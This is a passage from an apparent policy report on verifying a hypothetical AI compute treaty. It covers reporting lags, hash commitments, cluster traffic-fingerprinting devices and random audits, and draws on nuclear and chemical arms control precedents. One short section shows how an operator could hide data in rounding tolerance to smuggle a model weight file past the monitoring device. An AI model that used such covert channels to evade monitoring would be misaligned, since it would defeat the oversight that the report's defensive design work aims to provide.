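Could Arcadia report every week but average over a longer period? Suppose each weekly declaration gives the total for the previous 13 weeks. A rival can subtract last week's total from this week's:

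change in total = usage in the newest week − usage in the week that dropped out.

When the run starts, the total jumps by 9.3 − 2.6 = 6.7 million chip-hours, and the rival sees the start as clearly as before. Averaging hides dates only if the periods do not overlap, so declarations come less often and the verifier waits longer.

Rounding has a similar drawback. A forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, almost the same as the jump. If Arcadia rounded its figures coarsely enough to hide a permitted run's first week, the rounding could also hide a forbidden run.

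A treaty could avoid some of this by giving detailed figures to the treaty body and quarterly totals to everyone else. Coe and Vaynman discuss such third-party monitors and warn that a state may doubt their impartiality. Commitments, which fix a record's content without revealing it, can also ease the conflict.

Reports accumulate even with a long lag and a long averaging period. Daley warns that a state has to consider what a rival may later infer from stored data with better AI systems. Suppose a rival has kept three years of Arcadia's weekly figures, each delivered after a 26-week lag. When an Arcadian company releases a model, the rival looks for the matching jump in the figures and estimates how much computing the model took. After several releases, it can compare these estimates with the models' abilities and judge how efficient the company's methods are. The lag hardly matters, because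 the rival can't match a model to the figures until the model is released.

A reporting delay also fails to hide activity that follows a regular schedule. If a laboratory starts a large run every 13 weeks, a six-month-old report is enough to predict roughly when the current run began. The whole archive may therefore become more valuable over time, even though each report loses value under the decay model.

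Daley proposes limiting how long the treaty body keeps data and testing in advance what someone could infer from repeated reports combined with other sources. He would also give the state evidence it can audit of what the body collected and passed on. He points to early work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole treaty could withstand a hostile state. These limits would not bind national intelligence agencies. Arcadia can keep its detailed logs at home for inspectors, but once a rival government has a copy of a declaration, nobody can make sure the government deletes it.

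### What happened with a 45-day lag for investors

American securities law gives researchers a rare chance to observe how people use a permitted delay. Investment institutions that manage at least $100 million in US-listed shares must disclose their quarter-end holdings on Form 13F within 45 days. In the terms used for Arcadia, the form is a holdings declaration with a three-month interval and a lag of up to 45 days. Other investors can compare two forms to infer what an institution bought and sold in between, much as a rival could compare two declarations about chips.

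In 2013 the New York Stock Exchange's parent company and two other groups asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to cut the lag from 45 days to two. Davis Polk's *Investment Advisers and Investment Companies Oppose Rulemaking Petition* reports that fund industry associations objected, arguing that faster disclosure would help copycats, who imitate a successful portfolio without paying for the research. They also feared front-runners, who guess an institution's next trade and make it first. A petition on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance site calls the 45-day lag a leftover from the time of paper filing.

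*Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?* (Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto, 2018) tested these explanations on filings from 1999 to 2012. The average institution waited 37 days. Thirty percent waited the full 45 days or longer, while 5 percent filed within two weeks, which shows that many institutions could have reported sooner.

Institutions in the middle of a long series of similar trades did not wait longest to report, as they should have if they feared imitation. Institutions waited longer when clients had put in or withdrawn a lot of money, especially after withdrawals, which force a fund to sell and make its next trades easier to guess. This fits the fear of front-running, but the pattern appeared only among index funds and other less active investors. Hedge funds and active managers delayed more after buying shares that gave them extra votes in a company's decisions,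 apparently to hide their voting power from the company.

It is less clear whether the delay works. Christoffersen and colleagues cite one study which concludes that the lag makes copying unprofitable, and two which find that a copycat can still beat the original fund after its fees. Some information stays useful to rivals for more than 45 days. Institutions may ask the regulator for permission to leave particular holdings out of the form for longer. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do Institutional Investors Have an Ace up Their Sleeves?*, found that these confidential holdings performed unusually well for up to four months after the end of the quarter. The ordinary lag covers little more than a third of that time. The firms had chosen to hide these holdings, so information about most of a portfolio probably loses its value to rivals sooner.

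Markets are an imperfect guide to relations between states, but a compute treaty could borrow from them the idea of a short general lag, with longer lags on request. The treaty body would have to examine each request closely, because those with the most valuable secrets would be most likely to apply, and a government hiding a run would have the same reason to ask for more time.

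## Committing to a record now and opening it later

With a 26-week reporting lag, Arcadia would have half a year to adjust its figures to fit whatever its partners had found out. A commitment prevents this without shortening the lag. Arcadia promptly sends its partners a short value that fixes the content of its record, and shows them the record later.

### How to make and open a commitment

Committing to a record in this way relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file.

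Suppose Arcadia's data centre D spent 12.4 million chip-hours on training in the first quarter of 2030. Arcadia would then take these steps:

1. The operator writes the record in a format that the treaty prescribes, with the site, the period and the figure.
2. It generates a long random number and stores it with the record.
3. It hashes the record and the random number together. The result is the commitment.
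4. Arcadia delivers the commitment to the treaty body, which notes when it arrived.
5. On the opening date, Arcadia hands over the record and the random number. The treaty body hashes them and compares the result with the value from step 4. If the two match, Arcadia has not changed the record since.

The random number stops a rival from guessing the record. Data centre D has 10,000 chips, so it can use at most 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the treaty rounds figures to the nearest thousand, there are about 21,600 possible records. Without the random number, a rival could hash them all on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number, the rival would also have to guess which of about 10^77 values was used.

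Arcadia might try to cheat by preparing two records with the same hash, so that it could later open whichever suited it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), estimate that this would take about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits. For 256 bits that is about 3 × 10^38, far more than any computer could make. The more realistic danger is that mathematicians find a shortcut, as they did for an older hash function called SHA-1. Experts had expected the SHA-1 break for years, but a treaty record may also have to stay sealed for years. To reduce this risk, the parties can combine several hash functions so that the commitment holds as long as one of them is sound. Each side could then contribute a function that it trusts.

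The verifier can also supply its own random number for the state to include. If the treaty body sends its number on 31 March and receives the hash on 3 April, Arcadia must have made the commitment within those three days.

### Opening one record out of four

A single hash of the whole declaration would force Arcadia to open everything or nothing. A hash tree lets it open one part. Suppose Arcadia's 105,000 H100-equivalents are in four data centres: 40,000 in A, 30,000 in B, 25,000 in C and 10,000 in D. Arcadia makes a commitment for each record, with a separate random number, and then hashes the commitments in pairs:

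hash AB = hash(commitment A, commitment B)

hash CD = hash(commitment C, commitment D)

root = hash(hash AB, hash CD)

Arcadia sends the treaty body only the root. If the treaty body asks in June to see the record for D, Arcadia supplies the record, its random number, commitment C and hash AB. The treaty body calculates commitment D from the record and random number, combines it with commitment C to get hash CD, and combines that with hash AB to get a root. If this matches the root it received in April, the record for D was part of the original declaration. The treaty body learns nothing about how many chips are in A, B or C.

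Doubling the number of records in the tree adds only one hash to the proof, so a declaration with 1,024 records needs ten hashes.

Opening D does not confirm the national total, because the three closed records could add up to anything. To confirm the total, Arcadia could open them all or use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with such proofs to track warheads and show that a state is within a treaty's limits.

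### The 2019 escrow for nuclear declarations

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed their scheme for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States had asked for a full list of nuclear sites and stocks at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to pick targets if the talks collapsed. Under the escrow, North Korea would commit to a complete declaration at the outset and open it site by site as negotiations progressed.

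A tree with one entry per site would reveal roughly how many sites there are. The escrow avoids this by giving an entry to every point on a grid covering the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. The grid has 151,200 entries, of which only 100 to 200 would describe a real site. The rest are commitments to "nothing here", which look the same from outside as the entries for real sites.

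The outer layer of each site's record gives the location, type of facility and status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could therefore reveal that a storage site exists months before revealing its contents, and open the inner layer just before an inspection.

The grid also helps show whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the entry for that location. If the entry lists the site, both sides plan a later inspection. If the entry is marked "nothing here", inspectors make a special visit to check. North Korea cannot add the site after hearing the coordinates, so leaving it out at the start is risky.

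For regular reports, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each commitment and include a hash of the previous one. Arcadia's commitment for June would then contain a hash of its commitment for March. Arcadia could not secretly replace the March record later, because the new commitment would not match that hash.

Other nuclear proposals use much the same idea. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already proposed an escrow for warhead stocks. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes a state that voluntarily limits its missiles and makes cryptographically protected declarations so that others can confirm by satellite that certain silos are empty.

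### Hashing everything that enters and leaves a cluster

In the nuclear escrow, the state writes the record itself. At a data centre, a device could make the commitments directly from the network traffic, giving the operator less room to invent entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes such a device.

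The device sits on the cables that connect a cluster of AI chips with the outside world. It hashes the data passing in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibres. The operator can therefore see everything that goes to the verifier and recalculate each hash. The device also rewrites the technical labels on each packet of data and evens out the timing, since an operator could hide messages in either. The random values for the new labels come from a separate, small commitment scheme in which each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

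Later, an auditor picks a hash and asks for the data behind it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the auditor picks that hash, the operator sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the recorded one. Covering more packets with each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work per check. With one hash a month, the facility would have to repeat a month of computing to check it.

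Guessing is a problem here too, because a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a verifier could immediately identify a single token from its hash by looking it up. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could test 5.2 × 10^20 possibilities a month, enough to recover about seven tokens of ordinary text. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or using a hash that covers many packets.

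Storage would be affordable. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 1,260 petabytes of data in a year, and the disks to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost.

The device makes it harder to get a covertly trained model out of the cluster, but it does not stop the training run itself. Tiny rounding differences can change some of the tokens when the facility repeats a calculation, so the facility has to tolerate small mismatches. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Replaying calculations exactly would prevent this leak.

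### Sampling from committed records

Cankaya, the Oxford paper's lead author, has since drafted a wider system for MIRI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines the traffic hashes with a manifest in which the operator states what each stretch of traffic was for. The verifier draws hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside its own data centre. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the work and release a verdict only if they agree.

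Under the draft, the operator fails outright if the data is missing or does not match its hash. If the data matches but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have lied about the work or there may be a technical fault. They also investigate if the computers give different results from each other. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

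If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,000 random checks give the verifier a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. Arcadia's forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 3.1 percent of a quarter's chip-hours. If the records covered all of Arcadia's computing in equal pieces, and repeating the work always exposed a false one, 100 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding the run. Arcadia has to commit to its records before the verifier randomly chooses which ones to check, or it could prepare convincing evidence for just those 100. Random inspection of chips relies on the same principle.

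Cankaya expects that totals alone, such as the FLOP used for training, would not be enough to catch covert development, so the system records individual pieces of work. He also sees an advantage in opening records late, because the verifier can examine old records again with better software, and a cheat therefore has to get past tools that do not exist yet.

### How much of this exists

Hash functions, commitments and hash trees are ordinary software. The 2019 article illustrates the escrow with an imaginary storage site and does not report a trial with real declarations.

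The Oxford device is still a concept. Its designers ran a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They say the whole setup still needs testing, but expect a small team to build a demonstration device in a few months. Most of the parts have precedents. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans traffic of hidden messages at high speed, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic.

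Cankaya has written a proof-of-concept program that reproduces the exact arithmetic of a small language model, which is a step towards closing the leak through rounding differences. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, but they are slow, and in one demonstration, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one AI chip. Nobody has yet built the traffic-cleaning device in the fixed, dedicated circuits that the MIRI draft calls for, and the complete system exists only as a working draft, still open to corrections.

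### Two deadlines

A treaty that uses commitments needs one deadline for committing and another for opening.

The commitment deadline limits how long a state can wait before deciding what to say. Suppose a whistleblower reports in March that 10,000 chips at site C trained a secret model in January. If Arcadia has not yet committed to its January record, it can add an entry for permitted training at site C. If it committed in January, the record either accounts for those chips or contradicts the whistleblower. A 30-day deadline would be too long, because a 29-day run could finish before Arcadia had to commit to anything. Since a hash reveals almost nothing, the deadline can be as short as a day. Operators will make honest mistakes at that speed, so the treaty should let them file corrections that leave the original commitment in place.

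The opening deadline determines when the verifier can use the record and when rivals may learn from it. The reporting lag lasts until the record is opened, so if records stay closed for 26 weeks, even daily commitments cannot reveal a month-long run before it ends. To detect such a run while it is under way, someone must be able to demand that the records be opened early.

Suppose a run starts on 1 January and Arcadia commits to each day's logs the next day. On 10 January, a partner notices that a site supposedly under repair is giving off a lot of heat. If Arcadia has three days to open the site's logs and the analysis takes four, the treaty body has the results by 17 January, 12 days before the run would end.

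The research says little about who may demand this. In the nuclear escrow, the other state names a suspicious place. In the MIRI draft, the verifier draws at random and needs no grounds. A compute treaty could use both:

| Who may demand an opening | Evidence needed | What the state opens |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty body, by random draw | None, up to a yearly quota | The drawn records |
| A partner state, through the treaty body | A specific sign of a violation, such as a satellite image, a seller's delivery record or a witness | The records of the named site for the named period |
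| The treaty body, on its own initiative | A missing commitment, or two declarations that contradict each other | The records needed to resolve the problem |

The evidence required to open a record should depend on who sees the result. A rival government that received the records could use weak suspicions as a pretext for spying. If it could ask unlimited questions about coordinates, it could eventually map every site in Arcadia. If the records go only to the treaty body, or to a sealed room that returns a verdict, a plausible sign of a violation should be enough. Demanding near-proof would be self-defeating, because a partner that needed three weeks to assemble it would have about one week of a 29-day run left.

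A partner that makes an accusation also reveals to the accused what its own intelligence services can see. It may therefore prefer to stay silent, or to let the treaty body hide the partner's request among the random draws.

### What a commitment cannot guarantee

A commitment proves that Arcadia has not changed its record, but not that the record was true. If Arcadia hashes a false figure, the hash will match when the treaty body opens the record. Commitments still help, because Arcadia has to choose any lie early, before it knows what evidence will emerge. Devices that hash traffic directly leave it less room to lie, but only at the data centres that have them, and a hidden site makes no commitments.

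Arcadia can also refuse to open the record, or lose it. If it loses only the random number, nobody can confirm the record either. Arcadia has the most reason to refuse when the record would incriminate it, and it could blame a disk failure. Treating missing data as a failed check, as the MIRI draft does, discourages this but does not recover the information. That system also keeps confidential data, including encrypted copies, inside the operator's data centre, so the verifier depends on the state to preserve the evidence, as the IAEA did in Iran.

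### Iran's sealed recordings

In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out the monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Two days before the change took effect, Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary understanding. The agency's extra cameras and instruments would keep running for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran, where the agency could not view them. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran had committed to hand them over if the nuclear deal was restored. The IAEA hoped to use them to rebuild its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what Iran had made and where it was.

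According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), issued on 7 September, the two sides extended the arrangement by a month on 24 May. On 28 May, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding but would keep the recordings for up to a month. When that month ran out, Iran did not answer the agency's letters, and the agency had only informal indications that its equipment was still recording. Daily hashes from the equipment would have settled the question, since a missing hash would have shown that something had stopped.

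On 23 June 2021, an incident damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. When inspectors saw them in September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, and the IAEA asked Iran to find them.

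The equipment also needed servicing every three months, and that period ran out in late August. On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. The IAEA's follow-up report of 26 September 2021, which has the same title, records that inspectors did this everywhere except Karaj, where Iran refused them access. Iran allowed new cameras there in December, but the agency could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

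The IAEA reported on 9 June 2022 that the loss at Karaj ruled out a full account of the production of rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts, since February 2021. But if Iran had returned to the deal, the agency could still have checked whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings.

Then Iran stopped the recording. On 8 June 2022 it announced that it would remove the equipment installed under the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. About 40 cameras under its ordinary safeguards agreement were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The first cameras came down the next day, at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Esfahan, and were stored there with their data under IAEA seals. The agency estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to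 four weeks. A gap of that length would be too long for AI chips, because a 29-day training run could almost fit into it.

The interruption lasted much longer. In September 2022 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that even if Iran returned to the deal, the agency would first have to establish whether the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. "Even then, considerable challenges would remain," he said, as The Jewish Press (2022) reported. In its report of 3 September 2025, the IAEA said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that continuity.

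It is unclear whether Iran ever released the recordings or whether they still exist. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran Research Centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan), and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the normal implementation of safeguards was "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026).

Iran had tied the release to the revival of a political deal, so the recordings stayed closed while the talks continued without a deal. A compute treaty could set a fixed opening date and make missing it a violation in itself. It would also need a plan for lost data. A hash could have proved that a surviving recording from Karaj was genuine, but it could not have replaced the missing one. An encrypted copy stored in a third country could have replaced it, although Iran might still have refused to hand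 over the key.

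## How arms control treaties combine regular exchanges with notices of change

Most arms control treaties require a full account at regular intervals, along with prompt notices of changes or advance warnings of certain activities. Arcadia's quarterly declaration, seven-day notice of a chip delivery and 30-day notice of a training run follow the same pattern.

The table covers five regimes:

- New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026.
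- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended in 2019, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.
- The Vienna Document is a political agreement under which 57 states, mostly European, report on their armed forces.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and monitors civilian plants that could help to make them.
- Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have agreed to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures.

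The longest wait runs from just after one cut-off date to the deadline for the next regular report.

| Regime | Interval | Lag | Longest wait | Event notices | Advance notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 6 months | 45 days | 7½ months | Change in a missile's status: within 5 days | Solid-fuel missile leaving its factory: 48 hours; test launch: 24 hours |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | 30 days | 7 months | Completed movement or elimination: within 48 hours | Start of elimination: 30 days |
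| Vienna Document | 1 year | −17 days | 11½ months | Explanation of unusual activity: within 48 hours of a request | Large exercise: 42 days |
| CWC, most listed chemicals | 1 year | 90 days | 15 months | – | Planned activity: 60 days before the year begins; later additions: 5 days |
| BWC reports | 1 year | 105 days | 15½ months | Unusual disease outbreak: "promptly" | – |

New START's regular reports were less frequent than Arcadia's quarterly ones, but its five-day notices made reporting much faster for the changes they covered.

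### The New START database

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes a system in which a database listed the number, type and location of each side's weapons, notices reported changes, and inspections confirmed this information. Each country also watched the other with satellites.

The first version of the database described both forces as of 5 February 2011, the day the treaty took effect. The governments had to exchange it by 22 March, 45 days later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A Defence IQ timetable sets the deadline for the first update at 225 days after the treaty took effect, or six months plus about 45 days. Later exchanges had cut-off dates of 1 March and 1 September. Reuters reported that each side also broke down its missiles, bombers and warheads by base.

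The notices followed a standard form. In the text on the US Department of Defense website, every notice has a code with the sender, the year and a number. Numbering takes little effort and lets a partner detect a missing notice, for example when it receives 211 and 213 but not 212. The earlier START I treaty, whose text the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, had the same five-day deadline for notices of change. It also let a state replace some parts of a six-monthly update with a statement that nothing had changed, similar to the "nothing to declare" line in nuclear safeguards.

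By February 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, about 2,000 a year, compared with two full data exchanges a year. They had also carried out 328 inspections.

Under New START, a new missile counted when it first left its factory. If it used solid fuel, the country that owned it had to announce its departure 48 hours in advance. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, explains that these notices help the other side follow missile movements by satellite. Under START I, American inspectors had lived beside the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what came out. New START ended that arrangement and relied on the notice instead. Advance notice can replace some of a resident inspector's work if the verifier has another way to observe the missiles.

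A state could remove missiles and bombers from the count by following set procedures to destroy them or convert them to another use, and reporting that it had done so. Conversions caused one of the treaty's longest disputes. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently disabled some submarine launch tubes and bombers. A compute treaty would invite the same dispute if it let a state remove chips from the count by declaring them modified for inference only.

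Telemetry, the data that a missile transmits in flight, had the slowest timetable. After each year ended, the two sides exchanged recordings from up to five of that year's test launches, and the country that launched the missile chose which tests to share. Recordings from a January test could therefore stay private for more than a year. This was acceptable because none of the treaty's limits depended on telemetry. If checking a limit requires a figure, the treaty can't let the state choose which samples to hand over or deliver them a year later.

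Under START I, the other government also received data before the public did. It had the six-monthly figures within 30 days of the cut-off date, while the US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty* lists them as "releasable after three months". Arcadia could use such a rule to delay third countries' access to its figures, but the rule would not help if the partner receiving them was the rival it feared.

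### One missile between two exchanges

A single American missile can illustrate what the notices added. If it sits in its silo on 1 March with one warhead, it counts towards all three of the treaty's limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

On 10 April a crew removes the missile from its silo for maintenance. Both become "non-deployed", and the United States has until 15 April to give notice of the change. The first two totals fall by one, but the empty silo still counts towards the third limit of 800. According to the Senate analysis, negotiators wanted that limit to prevent either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. The database changes again when the missile moves to a maintenance site.

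The crew puts the missile back on 20 July, and the notice is due by 25 July. On 1 September the missile is in its silo with one warhead, as it was on 1 March.

The two regular exchanges would show no change at all, although the missile had spent 101 days somewhere else. Only the notices record the round trip. The regular exchange has a different use, which is to catch mistakes in the notices:

previous total + reported additions − reported removals = new total.

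If the two sides of this equation differ, somebody has missed a notice or filed a wrong one, and finding the error requires searching only six months of records.

Both totals come from the same government, so inspectors have to test them. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the base only after landing. At a missile base, officers told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, a single inspection would have a 10 percent chance of finding one, and ten inspections would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10). Shavit applies the same sampling principle to chips, with far more samples.

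### What happened after Russia stopped reporting

Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear sites, and in November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the treaty required such a meeting within 45 days of the requested date. Russia refused to reschedule, and the United States then declared that it could not certify Russian compliance.

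President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Russian officials promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped data exchanges and consultations. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice, but Russia suspended its participation without giving the United States any notice period in which to adjust. Two of the treaty's American negotiators, quoted by Lawfare, pointed out that it had no provision for suspension, and the United States considered the step legally invalid.

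Washington responded in stages. In March it stopped providing its six-monthly data but continued to send the other notices. In June it also withheld telemetry and notices about the location of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presented these measures as lawful retaliation. Because the reporting duties were separate, the United States could withhold information step by step without leaving the treaty. But each step also reduced what the two sides knew about each other, and none persuaded Russia to resume participation.

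Both countries kept one kind of report, the advance notice of a ballistic missile launch, which a separate 1988 agreement also requires. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko explained that a country that knows a test is coming is less likely to mistake it for an attack. That benefits the sender as much as the receiver. When relations collapse, countries don't have this reason to keep sending reports that mainly help a partner catch violations. A compute treaty could put its notices of dangerous AI incidents in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over chip counts would not end them too.

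Russia's last regular declaration gave 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September 2022, one below the limit. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia was still not providing notices, data updates or telemetry in 2024. The department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit that year, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. Satellite images can show a silo or a submarine in port, but not the number of warheads inside a missile. The United States could still estimate Russia's missile holdings reasonably well, but its information about how many warheads those missiles carried became more out of date every month.

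New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the duty to exchange data ended with it. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump praised the idea, but TASS reported that there was no official response. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), there was still no dialogue six months after the treaty expired because Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned senators that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles if the United States began to expand its own deployed force. Without the treaty, Russia would have no duty to report the added warheads.

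Some reporting inside the United States lapsed as well. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, lists several duties that the Senate had imposed only for as long as the treaty was in force. One was a yearly certification that American satellites and other technical means were good enough to monitor Russia. Governments that sign a compute treaty should therefore base their companies' reporting duties on ordinary domestic law, so that each government would at least still know what its own companies were doing if the treaty collapsed.

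### The missile that was never in the database

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapons, so its reporting focused on eliminating them. A state gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, which let inspectors watch, and reported the result within 48 hours. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles this way.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because no declared missiles were left to count. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. More frequent data exchanges would not have settled the matter, because Russia would have left the missile out of all of them. American intelligence agencies made the case instead, which took them years. The IAEA had the same problem with undeclared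 nuclear sites in the 1990s.

### Reports about the future

Under the Vienna Document, the reporting lag is negative because states deliver their figures by 15 December for forces as of the following 1 January. They can do this because an army knows in December roughly how many tanks it will have two weeks later. By reporting early, states also commit to figures that inspectors can check from the first day of the year.

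States must also announce an exercise at least 42 days in advance if it involves 9,000 or more troops or certain numbers of heavy weapons. They must invite foreign observers if it reaches 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, and several Western governments believed the true number was far higher. If the troops are not told about an exercise in advance, the state only has to report it when it begins. Russia used this exception repeatedly for large "snap" exercises. If a compute treaty exempted urgent training runs from advance notice, states would probably use that exemption repeatedly too.

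If a state sees unusual military activity, it can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did so on 11 February 2022 about the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer in time, and it invaded on 24 February. The missed deadline gave Ukraine's partners early, public evidence that Russia was refusing to explain itself, but the procedure could do no more than that because it only leads to meetings.

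The CWC requires states to declare both planned and past activities. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, and those on Schedules 2 and 3 also have civilian uses. Suppose an Arcadian factory plans to make 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in 2030. Arcadia declares the plan by early November 2029. In June 2030 the factory decides to make a second listed chemical as well, and Arcadia must declare the change at least five days before production starts. By 31 March 2031 Arcadia declares what the factory actually made. Inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, can compare all three declarations with the plant's own records.

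A party could evade this comparison by declaring every activity it might carry out, so that nothing it does later looks like a deviation. A treaty can discourage this if it calls for an explanation when a declared activity does not take place.

The CWC's reporting record is mixed, even among states with nothing obvious to hide. Initial declarations were due 30 days after the convention took effect for a state. The United States joined in 1997 as one of the first members but delivered its declaration on the chemical industry only in 2000, about three years late, because Congress was slow to pass the law that let the government collect the data from companies. Syria did better on punctuality, submitting its initial declaration on time in 2013, but the declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it more than a dozen times over the following years, and OPCW experts still did not consider it accurate.

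### Yearly reports that nobody checks

Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. They list high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories and similar facilities. The convention has no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report. For about three decades, until the early 2020s, fewer than half of its members filed a report in a typical year.

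Some of the reports that did arrive were false. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in its 1992 report. Reporting monthly instead of yearly would not have solved this problem, because the Soviet Union could have repeated the same false statement every month and other members would have had no better way to disprove it.

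Low participation also makes a missing report weak evidence of a violation. When half the members file nothing, a missing report may mean a secret programme, but it more likely means that a small health ministry had other priorities. Under New START, with two parties and frequent messages, a missing exchange was major news. In a compute treaty, a missed deadline would count as a warning only if nearly all chip-owning members normally reported, which is a reason to keep the forms short for states with few chips.

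### Counting chips and following their work

The missile treaties are a good model for declaring chip holdings, because inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, and a chip usually stays in the same building for years. Arcadia's partners could copy New START almost directly, with a full count every quarter, a notice of each delivery or transfer within days, and inspections that compare the records with the chips in the racks. If Arcadia declared 100,000 H100-equivalents in December and reported a delivery of 5,000 in February, but the March count found 104,000, the treaty body would have only one quarter's notices to check for the missing 1,000.

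New START tracked hundreds of launchers on each side, while Arcadia has around 100,000 chips, so notices would have to cover shipments instead of single chips. The INF Treaty's rule on elimination is also worth copying. If Arcadia could remove old chips from its total just by reporting that it had scrapped them, it could move them to a hidden site instead. Thirty days' notice would let inspectors watch the chips being shredded.

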